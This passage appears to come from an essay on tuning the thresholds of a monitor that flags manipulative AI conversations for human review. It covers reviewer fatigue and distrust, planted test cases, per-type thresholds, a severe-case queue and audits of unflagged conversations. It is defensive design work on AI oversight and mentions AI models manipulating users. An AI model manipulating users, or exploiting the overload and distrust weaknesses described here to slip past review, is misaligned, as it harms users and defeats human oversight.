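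The result also depends on the order of the reviews. In Turan's simulation, extra escalations do harm because they delay some dangerous actions until the reviewer is tired. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding less risky ones at the end could not affect the earlier decisions, and even a tired reviewer who catches 20% of the remaining danger is better than no reviewer. A team that reviews conversations afterwards can sort its queue by score, but a coding agent needs its approvals in the order it works, so the guard can't rearrange them.

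Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to FALCON, a system that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built to divide cases between an AI model and a person. FALCON keeps count of the cases the person has handled and takes that into account when assigning the next one. The person's accuracy first rises during a warm-up and then falls along an S-shaped curve:

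accuracy = lowest + (peak − lowest) / (1 + exp(k(w − m)))

Here w is the number of cases handled so far, m is the number at the midpoint of the decline, and k sets how steep the decline is. With a peak of 95% and a lowest level of 50%, accuracy at the midpoint is 72.5%.

Zhang and colleagues trained FALCON on image classification with simulated people and limited how many cases each person received. On all four sets of images, it was more accurate for a given share of human work than earlier methods, which treat human accuracy as constant. When the simulated person stayed more than 80% accurate throughout, dividing the work was no better than leaving it all to one party. Allowing for fatigue is therefore most useful when people's performance falls a long way.

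The researchers also used one curve from real people, from a 1997 study of mammogram readers whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 continuous readings. They lost about 0.12 percentage points per reading, far less than the two points per review that Turan assumed. If recall fell in a straight line and the true cases were spread evenly, average recall over the session would be 72% and the elasticity about 0.08. At the textbook threshold, extra flags stop adding to the number caught only when the elasticity is above 0.2. Tiredness on this scale would therefore justify only a small increase in the threshold, to allow for the reviewers' time. Distrust, or a queue that reviewers cannot finish, could justify a much larger increase.

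DeCCaF, an earlier system, limits how many alerts each reviewer receives but doesn't model fatigue. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) used it to divide alerts about possibly fraudulent bank account applications between a classifier and nine simulated analysts, each better at some kinds of case than others. DeCCaF estimated who was most likely to decide each case correctly, then looked for the best overall allocation within everyone's limits. This cut the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. A team monitoring for manipulation could similarly send financial conversations to a reviewer who knows financial products.

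In DeCCaF, an analyst's error rate stays the same however many alerts arrive. In FALCON and in Turan's simulation, the rate depends on the number of cases but not on how many were false. None of the three could represent the West African air traffic controllers, some of whom suppressed their conflict alerts even though they received fewer than one a day. A model for manipulation flags would need to include both workload and distrust.

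### Measuring base rates, capacity and response

To use these calculations, an operator has to replace the assumed numbers with measured ones. The five steps are to estimate base rates, measure the reviewers' capacity and response, set the thresholds, audit unflagged conversations, and revise.

The operator should estimate a separate base rate for each main type of conversation. Suppose 8% of relationship conversations and 0.1% of all others were manipulative, figures similar to the measured rates of potential harm in Claude conversations. With a d′ of 3 and reviewers who act on a share of alarms equal to the PPV, the best thresholds would be 2.2 for relationship conversations and 3.5 for the rest. Reviewers would catch about 66% of the manipulation in relationship conversations and 18% in the rest.

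Capacity depends on how long each flag takes to review, and there is no standard figure for this. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) reports no known model, accepted in practice, for estimating how long an analyst needs for a given alert. Ndichu and colleagues likewise define alert fatigue by tolerances that differ from site to site. A review team can take the times from its own software, but it should record true and false flags separately. If a false flag takes ten minutes and a true one takes forty, because the reviewer has to write it up and contact the client, a queue of 195 false and 55 true flags takes 69 hours, compared with 42 if every flag took ten minutes. Raising the threshold increases the share of true flags, so a team may be able to handle fewer flags in the same time.

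To measure the response, the operator can plant known cases of manipulation in the queues of three randomly chosen groups of reviewers:

| Group | Weekly queue | PPV before planted cases |
|---|---|---|
| A | The 400 highest-scoring conversations | 15% |
| B | A random half of group A's queue | 15% |
| C | The 200 highest-scoring conversations | 26% |

Groups A and B differ only in workload, so a higher catch rate in B would suggest overload. Groups B and C have equally long queues, so a higher catch rate in C would suggest that reviewers respond to the PPV. The comparison will be misleading if planted cases are easier to recognise in C than in B. Each group needs about 140 planted cases for a good chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 65% and 80%. Spreading them over ten weeks would add only 14 a week to each queue, but even these would raise the PPV that reviewers experience.

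Reviewers will probably respond to the PPV less strongly than full matching implies. If the catch rate is proportional to the PPV raised to some power a, the operator should stop when the next flag's probability is:

p = PPV × a / (1 + a)

Full matching corresponds to a = 1, and the operator would stop adding flags when the next one's chance of being true fell to half the PPV. If group B caught 60% of its planted cases and group C caught 72%, a would be about one third. The operator could then keep adding flags until the next one was about a quarter as likely to be true as the average flag.

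### Setting a threshold for each type of conversation

If reviewers have a fixed capacity and misses are equally harmful in every type of conversation, the operator should divide that capacity so that the last flag reviewed from each type is equally likely to be true. Suppose the last flag has a 30% chance of being true in conversations about relationships and a 5% chance in conversations about software. Reviewing more relationship flags and fewer software flags would then catch more manipulation for the same amount of work.

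The same probability of manipulation usually corresponds to different scores in different kinds of conversation. To send reviewers every conversation with at least a 20% chance of being manipulative, the monitor in the example would need a threshold of 1.85 for relationship conversations and 3.34 for those with a base rate of 0.1%. A single threshold of 2.5 would miss some relationship conversations with well over a 50% chance of being manipulative, while flagging some in the other group with only a 2% chance.

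The choice of rule depends on how the reviewers' catch rate responds in the measurements. If the catch rate barely changes between the groups, the operator can fill the reviewers' capacity with the highest-scoring conversations, down to the textbook threshold. If the catch rate falls with workload, the elasticity rule gives a shorter queue. If the catch rate depends on the PPV, the operator should first try to remove false flags without losing true ones, for example by adding a second check that uses different evidence. If the PPV is still too low, the operator should then raise the threshold.

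### A separate threshold for severe cases

A rule that maximises the number of manipulative conversations caught gives equal weight to a pushy restaurant recommendation and a lie about someone's pension. Severe cases are rarer, which is a reason to raise the threshold, but missing one does far more harm, which is a reason to lower it.

Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains severe manipulation, and missing it is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. If a monitor detects severe cases with a d′ of 3, the textbook threshold is 2.27. In 100,000 conversations, the monitor would flag about eight of the ten severe cases and about 1,160 harmless conversations, so about one flag in 150 would be correct.

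If the operator put those flags in the same queue as the 54 from the 3.50 threshold, the queue's PPV would fall from 57% to about 3%. Reviewers who matched their response rate to the PPV would then ignore nearly all the flags, including those for the severe cases the operator most wanted them to catch.

The severe flags therefore need their own queue as well as their own threshold. Reviewers should have to open every flag in it, following the recommendation from the chemical plant experiments for alarms where a miss is much worse than a false alarm. At ten minutes each, the 1,168 flags would take about 195 hours a week, the work of five people. A second check that caught 90% of severe cases and had a false-alarm rate of 10% would cut the queue to about 123 flags, or 20 hours a week, if its errors were independent of the monitor's. It would also miss about one of the eight severe cases. Because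 most of the remaining flags would still be false, this queue needs its own planted cases to test whether reviewers are reading the flags properly.

### Auditing and revising the thresholds

Raising the threshold from 2.50 to 3.50 increases the number of unflagged manipulative conversations from 31 to 69 per 100,000. The team may have fewer false alarms in its queue and a higher catch rate, so its reports would look better even if more users were coming to harm. Checking a random sample of unflagged conversations would help reveal this. At the 3.50 threshold, a sample of 3,000 should contain about two manipulative ones, so finding ten would be a clear sign that the monitor was performing worse than expected.

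Auditing the reviewers also requires random selection. Alves and colleagues point out that assigning the hardest cases to the best analysts will make those analysts look worse. They suggest occasionally giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, to compare analysts fairly and to detect changes in how they decide.

The operator will have to revise the thresholds when the AI model, the monitor, the mix of conversations or the reviewers change. Roulston and Smith note that compliance may depend on recent false alarms, in which case the best threshold shifts over time. When the operator raises a threshold to reduce false alarms, reviewers' learned distrust may take weeks to fade, so an early test could miss the benefit. The operator should tell reviewers about the improvement, keep a randomly chosen group on the old threshold, and compare the share of planted cases each group catches over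 several weeks. If reviewers with the higher threshold don't catch a larger share, the operator should lower it again, because it is only adding misses.
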